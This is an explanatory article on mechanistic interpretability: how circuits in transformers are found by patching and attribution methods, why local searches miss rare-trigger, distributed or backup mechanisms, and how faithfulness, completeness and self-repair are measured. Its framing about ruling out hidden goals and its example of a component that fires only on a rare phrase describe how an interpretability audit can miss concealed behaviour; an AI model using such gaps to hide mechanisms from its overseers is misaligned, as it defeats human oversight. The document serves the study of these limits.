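# Local and global explanations of model behaviour, and the mechanisms that local searches miss

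## How circuits are found, and three ways an explanation can be local

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by examining its internals. Researchers usually compare it to reverse engineering, where a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. With language models, much of the work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers think produces a given behaviour, such as following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". A component is any part of the model whose output researchers can change separately.

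Most of these searches are local. A researcher picks one prompt or one narrow task, changes one component at a time, and follows the strongest links back from the output. The result is a local explanation, which holds for the chosen inputs and for small changes to the intact model (the model as it normally runs, with nothing removed or replaced). A global explanation would hold for every input, and researchers who attempt one usually try to derive it from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The difference matters most to people who want to use interpretability to rule something out, such as a hidden goal, because a search can find a real mechanism and still miss others.

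### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then keeps a running sum for each token position, and every layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers.

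A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) works on each position separately. With *a* for the combined output of a layer's heads and *m* for the output of its MLP, the update at each layer is

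stream after the layer = stream before the layer + *a* + *m*

After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and converts it into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Rome" is 1 higher than the logit for "Paris", the model gives "Rome" about 2.7 times the probability of "Paris".

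Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are very nearly a sum too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the layers' contributions to the logits add up if the rescaling factor is held fixed. It therefore makes sense to say that a particular head added 2 to the logit for "Rome".

A single head or MLP layer may take part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers who want finer units use features, which are directions in a component's activations (the values it outputs on a given input) that track a recognisable property, such as whether the text is in French. They often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active elements at a time.

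### Changing one part and watching the output

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. For example, a researcher sets one attention head to zero and checks whether the model still completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Zero may lie far outside the values a component normally produces, so the model can break even if the component was unimportant. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats earlier advice against zeros for this reason.

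Activation patching is more selective and uses two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and inserts the saved output at the same place. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the grammar, stays constant.

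Patching can go in either direction, and the two directions can give different results. If component C is active only when A and B both are, restoring A alone in a run on the wrong prompt does nothing, because B still has the wrong value. If either A or B is enough to activate C, spoiling A alone in a run on the right prompt does nothing, because B still activates C. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to argue that a null result from one direction of patching proves little by itself.

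Researchers often interpret such experiments in terms of total and direct effects. A component's total effect is how the output changes when researchers ablate it and let later components respond. Its direct effect is what it adds to the output itself, with all other components held fixed. If a head adds 2 to the logit for "Rome" and its output causes a later MLP layer to add 1 more, the head has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 3. The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect when later components compensate for part of the missing contribution, which researchers call self-repair.

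McGrath and colleagues point out that only a component that writes at the output's own token position can have a direct effect. Anything computed at an earlier token has to pass through at least one attention head before it can affect the answer. This restriction becomes important for long prompts.

### How a search proceeds

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that earlier manual studies had followed. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicits it, and a metric that measures it. The researcher then chooses units, such as heads and MLP layers, and represents the model as a graph with these units as nodes and an edge from each unit to every later unit that can take its output as input. Starting at the model's output, the researcher uses repeated patching to find which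 edges into it matter, then does the same for the units those edges come from.

One study that worked this way gave GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which should continue with a number above 17. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gave to the other numbers. For contrast, they used sentences whose start year ended in 01. They traced the comparison to MLP layers late in the model, then found the earlier attention heads that fed the start year to those layers. The same manual approach produced the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to predict "Mary" after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

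Conmy and colleagues automated the patching in an algorithm they named ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It begins with the whole graph and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node it tries to remove every incoming edge in turn, by giving that edge the value it has on a contrasting prompt. It then measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities that equals zero when they are identical. The algorithm cuts an edge for good if

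divergence without the edge − divergence with the edge < threshold

Both terms refer to the graph as pruned so far, so each cut needs only to have a small effect beyond that of the cuts before it. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which manual work had already found. It was less reliable elsewhere, where its results changed with the metric and the threshold, and in one case with the order in which it tried the edges. It also tended to miss heads that push against the right answer.

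ACDC is also slow, since every test requires running the model again. By the count of Hanna and colleagues, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the number rises steeply with size. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when an activation moves very slightly, and multiplying that rate by the full distance the patch would move the activation gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

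estimated effect = (activation on contrasting prompt − activation on original prompt) × gradient at the original prompt

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to every edge at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the entire graph with two forward passes and one backward pass and keeps the *k* edges with the largest scores. It recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. On the third task, in a small model that completes Python documentation, its scores agreed only weakly with the results of real patching (an R² of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect). EAP can evidently sort important edges from unimportant ones, at least on these tasks, even when its estimates of their effects are badly wrong.

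One cause is that a gradient measures sensitivity at a single point. If the output is insensitive to small changes in an activation there, the gradient is close to zero and so is the score, even where the full patch would change the answer. With KL divergence as the metric, this happens to every edge, because the divergence between the intact model and itself is zero, its minimum, where the gradient is also zero. Hanna and colleagues introduced a variant, EAP-IG, that averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts (they used five) instead of using only the original. Across six tasks, its scores correlated with real patching at above 0.8, and EAP's correlation was lower on every task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods.

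Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the main error in these estimates to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, was 2 to 66 times larger when measured through the whole network than at the patched component. The two measurements were almost uncorrelated, so the component's own behaviour was a poor guide to the error. Adding a curvature term to the estimate in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter model.

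Researchers combine these tools. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that they commonly rank edges by attribution and then confirm the highest-ranked ones with real patches. This saves a great deal of computation, but an edge with a falsely low score is never patched, so the error goes uncorrected.

### Local in inputs, in interventions and in structure

The distinction between local and global explanations is older than research on circuits. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines a local explanation as one valid near a given input or group of inputs, and a global one as valid over the whole input space. The standard local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain a classifier's label for a text, LIME deletes random words, records the classifier's outputs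 on the altered texts, and fits a linear formula to them, giving more weight to texts close to the original. The formula's coefficients show which words mattered. On a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, LIME revealed a reliance on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either topic. Global methods instead approximated the whole model with something readable, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) gives the usual objection, that a simple approximation of a complex model must be a poor one. *Why Should I Trust You?* also notes that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity", and proposes explaining a varied selection of inputs to give some view of the whole model.

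LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so its explanations can be local only with respect to inputs. Circuit searches also use the model's internals, so their explanations can be local in two more ways.

Circuit explanations can also be local in their inputs. A circuit search takes a dataset that stands for a task and returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) observes that no step in the usual procedure checks whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses a narrower input, looking for the circuit behind the answer to a single query. The contrasting prompt further limits which components a search finds. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two politicians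 but misses those that only register that the answer should be a country, because their output is the same on both prompts.

A search is local in interventions when it changes one component, or takes a derivative, and leaves everything else as in the intact model. Real patching and attribution patching differ in degree here, since a patch moves an activation the whole way to its new value and a derivative considers only an infinitesimal step. Neither measures what happens when two components change together. To second order, the joint effect of changing components *i* and *j* is

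effect of *i* alone + effect of *j* alone + interaction between *i* and *j*

and one-at-a-time testing never sees the last term. Zhang and Wang leave these interactions out of their correction too, noting that the cost of measuring all of them grows with the square of the number of components. ACDC is a partial exception, because by the end of a run it is testing edges in a model that it has already altered heavily. The alterations are whichever ones its order of search happened to produce, though, so it samples a few combinations and leaves most untried.

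An explanation is local in structure when the search builds its circuit outwards from parts already found. Once ACDC has cut every edge leaving a component, nothing that feeds the component can affect the output through it, so the algorithm will also cut the edges leading into it. An early component that influences the answer through thirty faint intermediaries can therefore disappear, even if its total effect is large. A single misjudged edge can also disconnect parts of a circuit. When Hanna and colleagues tested EAP on subject-verb agreement, it scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low, and its circuits contained many heads with no surviving source of information. After the researchers removed these dead ends, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left.

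A distant mechanism is computation that a local search can miss because it acts on inputs outside the dataset, matters only after other parts have changed, or is shared among many parts that are each too weak for the search to follow. "Distant" does not refer to the number of layers between components, which need not hide a mechanism. Every layer adds to the same stream, and what it adds persists until a later layer removes it, so a component near the end of the model can read what a component near the start wrote. Elhage and colleagues describe this with "virtual weights", which exist for any pair of layers and are the product of the weights one layer uses to write and the weights the other uses to read. The graphs that ACDC and EAP search include these long edges in the same way as short ones.

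Distance between token positions is a greater difficulty. Attention heads must carry information from the start of a long prompt to the end, perhaps in several steps, and each step is another place where a weak connection can fall below a threshold. Many searches also don't distinguish between positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines the attribution score as a sum over all positions in the text, so a component that raises the answer's score at one token and lowers it equally at another gets a total of zero. Makou and colleagues also define circuits as edges between components without reference to position, and they explicitly exclude specialisation at particular positions from their conclusions. Researchers can give each position its own node in the graph, but this makes the search far larger.

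### Two small examples

Suppose a model contains a component that outputs zero on ordinary text but adds 5 logits to a particular answer whenever a rare phrase appears. The phrase occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, and a researcher searches for circuits with a dataset of 1,000 prompts. The chance that the phrase is absent from the dataset is about 90%. If it is absent, zero ablation and patching from another prompt both replace zero with zero, while attribution patching and EAP-IG both multiply gradients by a difference of zero. All four methods give an effect of exactly zero, which is correct for those inputs.

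Even if the phrase appears once and the contrasting prompt lacks it, the usual averaging over the dataset reduces the effect from 5 to 0.005, which a threshold of 0.02 would discard. The only difficulty is choosing the inputs, since a researcher who knew the phrase could put it in one prompt of every pair and find the component with a single ablation.

Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 components, each adding 0.01 to the logit of the right answer, and a search discards any component with an effect below 0.02. Tested one at a time, all 100 are discarded. Together they add 1 logit, enough to move the model from an even choice between two answers to 73% confidence in the right one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the term "ADDER gate" for an arrangement in which inputs add up, and argues that a complete circuit has to include all of those inputs. In this example,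 the 100 scores are accurate and sum to 1, and the search loses the information only when it applies its threshold to each score separately.

ACDC compares each cut with the current graph, but it still removes the components. If the metric is the logit itself, each cut lowers it by another 0.01, and ACDC accepts every cut. With KL divergence, the early cuts add almost nothing and the later ones add more, but when the choice is between two answers, the largest increase from any of the hundred cuts is only a little over 0.002, and the total is about 0.11.

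One of the two mistakes is easier to discover than the other. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tests components one at a time to form a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which replaces everything outside the proposed circuit at once and checks whether the behaviour survives. A confirmatory test on the same dataset would reveal the omission of the 100 small components, because the circuit would fall a whole logit short of the full model, but it would not identify which components were missing. The test would not reveal the omission of the component that responds to the rare phrase if no prompt in the dataset contains that phrase, because the model would give the same answers with or without the component.

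## Faithfulness and completeness: when a circuit matches the model but leaves parts out

A circuit can pass a confirmatory test and still omit components that can do the task on every prompt in the dataset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran into this problem while working out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most later work on evaluating circuits starts from the tests they devised for their circuit, some of which it failed.

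### The indirect-object circuit

The task is indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two people and then mentions one of them again as the giver of something, so the next word should be the other name. In the example, "John" is the subject and "Mary" is the indirect object. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by its logit difference, which is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. The average across 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to giving "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

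Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the attention heads that carry out these steps, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they introduced, path patching. It measures how much one head affects a chosen later part of the model (the receiver) without going through any other head. They paired each sentence with a copy containing three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They ran the model on the original sentence, replaced the tested head's output with its output from the altered copy, held every other head at its original output, and recorded the resulting input to the receiver. They then ran the original sentence again, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one and letting everything after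 it respond normally, and judged that the path mattered if the logit difference fell sharply.

With the logits as the receiver, three heads stood out. They attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to. The researchers speculated that these negative name movers limit the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

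In the next round of path patching, the researchers looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". They found four heads that read from the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. By reversing each signal separately, the researchers estimated that position contributes about 2.3 to the logit difference and the name about 1.0. In a third round, they traced these signals to heads that detect the repetition.

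| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition from the previous-token heads' mark |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
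| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are ablated |

The researchers found the last class while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads ablated, heads that had contributed little before were now writing the answer, an instance of self-repair. They added the eight strongest that didn't already belong to another class, which brought the circuit to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head matters only at certain tokens, so the circuit contains just 1.1% of all head and token position pairs.

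The explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about the gift, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead did not have this effect.

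### Three criteria

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran it alone, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the altered sentences. They left the MLP layers in place. Write *F*(*C*) for the average logit difference of a circuit *C* run in this way, *F*(*M*) for that of the full model, and *K* for a set of components that a researcher removes from both. The three criteria are then:

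- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every set *K* inside the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component *v* in the circuit there is some set *K* of other components such that |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is large.

The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the logit difference.

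A simple example shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, which share no components, and joins their results with an OR, so that either one alone produces the right answer. Say the logit difference is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. *C*₁ alone is perfectly faithful because it scores 3, the same as the full model. If we remove *C*₁ from both the proposed circuit and the model, the proposed circuit is empty and scores 0, but the model still has *C*₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3, which is the largest possible here. *C*₂ alone is incomplete for the same reason, and only the two together are complete.

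The example also explains why the definition of minimality includes a set *K*. Removing one component from the combined circuit has no effect, because the other half still gives the answer, so testing components one at a time would make them all seem unnecessary. If the researcher first removes *C*₂, removing any necessary component of *C*₁ destroys the behaviour.

Automated searches tend to return only one of a model's alternative mechanisms. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that the smallest faithful circuit needs every input to an AND but only one input to each OR, so searching for a small, faithful circuit favours discarding the alternatives. The paper proposes patching in both directions during the search. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the circuits found this way did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by ordinary searches. Run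 alone, the two kinds of circuit matched the full model about equally well, so a faithfulness score would not have distinguished them.

### Looking for the worst removal

Completeness is a claim about every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million. To test each one, a researcher has to remove it from both the circuit and the full model, then run both on many sentences. Each additional component doubles the number of subsets. The 68 edges that ACDC kept for the year task have about 3 × 10²⁰.

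Wang and colleagues therefore sampled. They tried ten random subsets, and then removed each class of heads as a whole. By both methods the circuit looked complete, since it and the model stayed close after every removal. Their third method was a greedy search. Starting with nothing removed, it drew ten heads at random from those left in the circuit, removed whichever one widened the gap between circuit and model most, and repeated. This produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (It is a coincidence that the circuit's faithfulness is also 87%.)

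They ran the same tests on a naive circuit with half as many heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and several other heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit. Random and class-by-class removals easily showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept working after removals that disabled the naive circuit. Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

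The researchers' definition of completeness covers all subsets of the circuit, so one subset whose removal affects the circuit and the model differently is enough to show that the circuit of 26 heads is incomplete. The ten random subsets they tested were weak evidence of completeness, since there are about 67 million subsets. It is much harder to say what the circuit lacks, because the greedy search found mixtures, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, most of which the researchers could not interpret. A gap between the circuit and the model after removing all the name movers would be easier to interpret, since the missing parts would probably be other heads that can move names.

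A high score also doesn't prove that the intact model uses the missing parts, because removing heads may put the model into states that no real text would cause. The risk is greatest on the circuit's side of the comparison, where the test has already replaced almost 99% of the pairs of heads and positions with averages before it removes anything else. Gao and Gao (2026) show how much this can distort a result in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which studies how models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. To test the heads they had identified, they replaced all the others at the final position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the model's preference for the right label fell from 1.13 to −0.79 with the identified heads kept, −0.83 with a random set kept, and −0.82 with none kept, so the test could not separate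 a good circuit from a useless one. With replacements from closely matched prompts, the identified heads (by then a slightly larger set) retained about 60% of the preference, and random sets retained far less.

Wang and colleagues did use matched sentences, so their test was not as badly distorted as that. But they had no circuit known to be complete for comparison, so they couldn't know how high a greedy search would push the score of a correct one. Some incompleteness does come from heads that researchers can identify. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24 on their measure by adding heads found with a search for backups.

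The three criteria also don't cover the MLP layers. The circuit consists only of attention heads, and the tests for the criteria never ablate an MLP layer. In separate experiments, the researchers ablated the MLP layers one at a time, and only the first had a large effect. When they ablated all the others together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model now preferred the wrong name. The model therefore needs at least some of the later MLP layers, but the explanation gives them no role.

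### How small can a circuit be?

Minimality is easier to establish than completeness, because each component needs only one set *K* that reveals its contribution. Wang and colleagues found such a set for each of the 26 heads. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing the fourth lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. But two of the backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the original value, even with sets chosen to show their effect.

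*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out a weakness in the simpler test of removing one component at a time. A circuit may fail when any single component is removed but still work when several are removed together. Suppose one head adds 2 to the right answer and another subtracts 2. Removing either head changes the output, but removing both does not, so the circuit doesn't need the pair.

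A bigger problem for local searches is that components can have little effect individually but a large effect together. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao ablated 288 heads one by one. None changed the model's preference for the right label by more than 0.12, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. When they ablated together the 24 heads that seemed to reduce the preference most, it rose by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. They describe such groups as populations and don't claim that any single member is necessary in the intact model.

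### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the indirect-object circuit again with other reasonable methods. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the individual connections outside the circuit. When they did this while tracking the token positions at which each part of the circuit acts, as Wang and colleagues had, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores were lower when they ablated with values from a single altered sentence instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position without distinguishing those the circuit specifies. Makou and colleagues report a related effect in other models,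 where keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Scores also vary widely between sentences, which the average doesn't show. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Wang and colleagues' measure compares two averages, so a sentence on which the circuit's logit difference is much too large can offset one on which it is too small. For example, a circuit that recovered 174% of the logit difference on half the sentences and none on the rest could also score 87%.

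Some of this variation reflects a choice about what to explain. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences removes the information about which name to output but keeps the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with zero removes both. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that the correct circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts. They demonstrated this in a toy transformer whose full algorithm they knew. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. It belonged in the circuit under zero ablation, but not when they replaced its values with those from another input.

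### Statistical tests and a benchmark

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the search over subsets with three statistical tests. For equivalence, the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts (40% to 60%). For independence, the performance of the rest of the model, once the circuit is removed, should be unrelated to the full model's performance. For minimality, each edge should matter more than edges from random paths added to the circuit.

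They applied the three tests to six circuits. The two that programmers had built into toy transformers passed all three. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Of these, the circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object and year-comparison circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three.

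The equivalence test is very strict, because it counts how often the model and the circuit outperform each other and ignores by how much. A circuit that was 1% weaker than the model on every sentence would fail it. The failed independence test bears more directly on completeness, since it means the rest of GPT-2 small still carries information relevant to the task when the circuit is removed. The indirect-object circuit did well on easier tests. It was more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of its own size. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its edges with little effect on faithfulness, so besides being incomplete, the circuit includes some unnecessary edges.

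One of their results is a reason to be cautious about judging completeness by removal. When they removed parts by substituting values from altered sentences, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the indirect-object circuit alone, though this anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not a sufficient measure of its quality. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* relies on that kind of measure to compare search methods.

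Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned from individual circuits to the methods that find them. Their benchmark defines faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(nothing)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(nothing))

Here *F*(nothing) is the score with every component ablated, so 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour and 1 means that it matches the model. Each method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, which gives a curve of faithfulness against size. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find components that help performance. The area between the curve and 1, known as CMD, measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, and lower is better. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly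 including components that work against the right answer.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. For this model, they could measure how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Ranking of edges, known circuit |
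|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Real patching gives the exact effect of each edge, yet it did much worse than its approximations on two of the three models. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The method is slow, so they may have used too few examples, and the effects of ablating edges separately may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The second reason is not fully convincing on its own, because a method that considers many edges at once did not perform best either.

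Neither area measures completeness, because the benchmark never removes the same parts from both the circuit and the model to see whether the two still agree. In the example of two parallel circuits, a method that returned only *C*₁ would have a faithfulness of 1 at that size. The ranking on the known circuit can penalise omitting *C*₂, but only because the researchers already know which edges belong to the circuit.

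## Backup heads and self-repair: why removing a part can understate what it does

Self-repair hides most of the damage from ablating the three name movers in the indirect-object circuit, so they would seem hardly to matter if ablation were the only test. Researchers have since found self-repair in much larger models and on ordinary text, and traced some of it to specific causes. Depending on the cause, ablation may understate what a component does in the intact model, or it may be accurate while the component's direct effect overstates it.

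### A measure of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the quantity for a single attention head:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Ablation usually brings a head's direct effect to about zero. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, ablating it would therefore lower the logit by about 0.5 if later components didn't respond. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A fall of 0.5 would mean no repair. A fall of 0.7 would give −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage, because later components do worse without the head's output. The logit can also rise, which means later components have more than made up for the loss.

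### The Hydra effect

The first evidence outside GPT-2 small came from McGrath and colleagues. They studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured how much each layer added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its outputs on other prompts and measured the later layers' contributions again.

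For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although it should be at least as large if later layers build on the ablated one. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and the heads of layer 20 contributed much more than before, while other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one. Several late MLP layers that had lowered the answer's logit in the intact model also lowered it less after the ablation.

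These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. For ablations at layer 23, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the later response. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss the model recovered. Nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers suppressing the logit less, and very little came from other heads taking over.

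The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit suggested that dropout might explain its backup heads. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so the network learns to work without any one of them. OpenAI used it to train GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair.

They used a toy model to separate two ways in which an ablation can have no effect. A component outputs *x*, a later component responds with *f*, and the final output is *x* + *f*. In the intact model *x* equals some input *u*. The response can take one of two forms:

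- Erasure: *f* = −*x*, so the later component cancels whatever the first one writes.
- Self-repair in a narrow sense: *f* = 0 while *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise, so the later component acts only when the first one fails.

With *u* = 2, the results are:

| | Response, intact | Output, intact | Response, *x* ablated | Output, *x* ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair (narrow) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

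In both rows the component has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0, and Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 2. Under erasure, ablation correctly shows that the component contributes nothing to the intact model's answer, but in the other case it hides the fact that the component supplies the whole answer. A measurement of self-repair therefore can't show by itself that ablation has understated a component's contribution.

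### Individual heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time in Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models that differ in size but share their training data. On a million tokens of that data, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, especially in later layers, ablation hurt the model's predictions less than the head's direct effect implied. They found the same pattern in other sizes of Pythia and in other model families.

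The repair was partial on average and varied widely. Ablating a single head could do damage nearly equal to its full direct effect on one token and none on the next, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect with no clear relation to the damage from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism or simple rule was unlikely to explain all of this.

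Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what self-repair means for circuit searches. A search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so underestimating their effects by half would seldom change the decision. This argument is reasonable when repair is partial, but it is weaker for the narrow tasks that circuit researchers tend to choose, where repair can be nearly complete, as it was for the name movers. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that such cases occur, and that uneven repair could also put borderline components on the wrong side of a threshold.

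### Repair that comes from normalisation

Some self-repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits (LayerNorm in GPT-2 and Pythia) rather than from other heads or MLP layers. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number, so they grow.

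Write *S* for the scaling factor before the ablation and *S*′ for the factor after it. For a head with nothing downstream except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale repairs 0.29 of the lost 0.5 because it applies to all of the remaining 14.5.

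The choice of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest when the researchers replaced its output with output from other text, 99% when they used an average, and 100% when they used zero. Zero-ablating another head, in the final layer, sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been helping.

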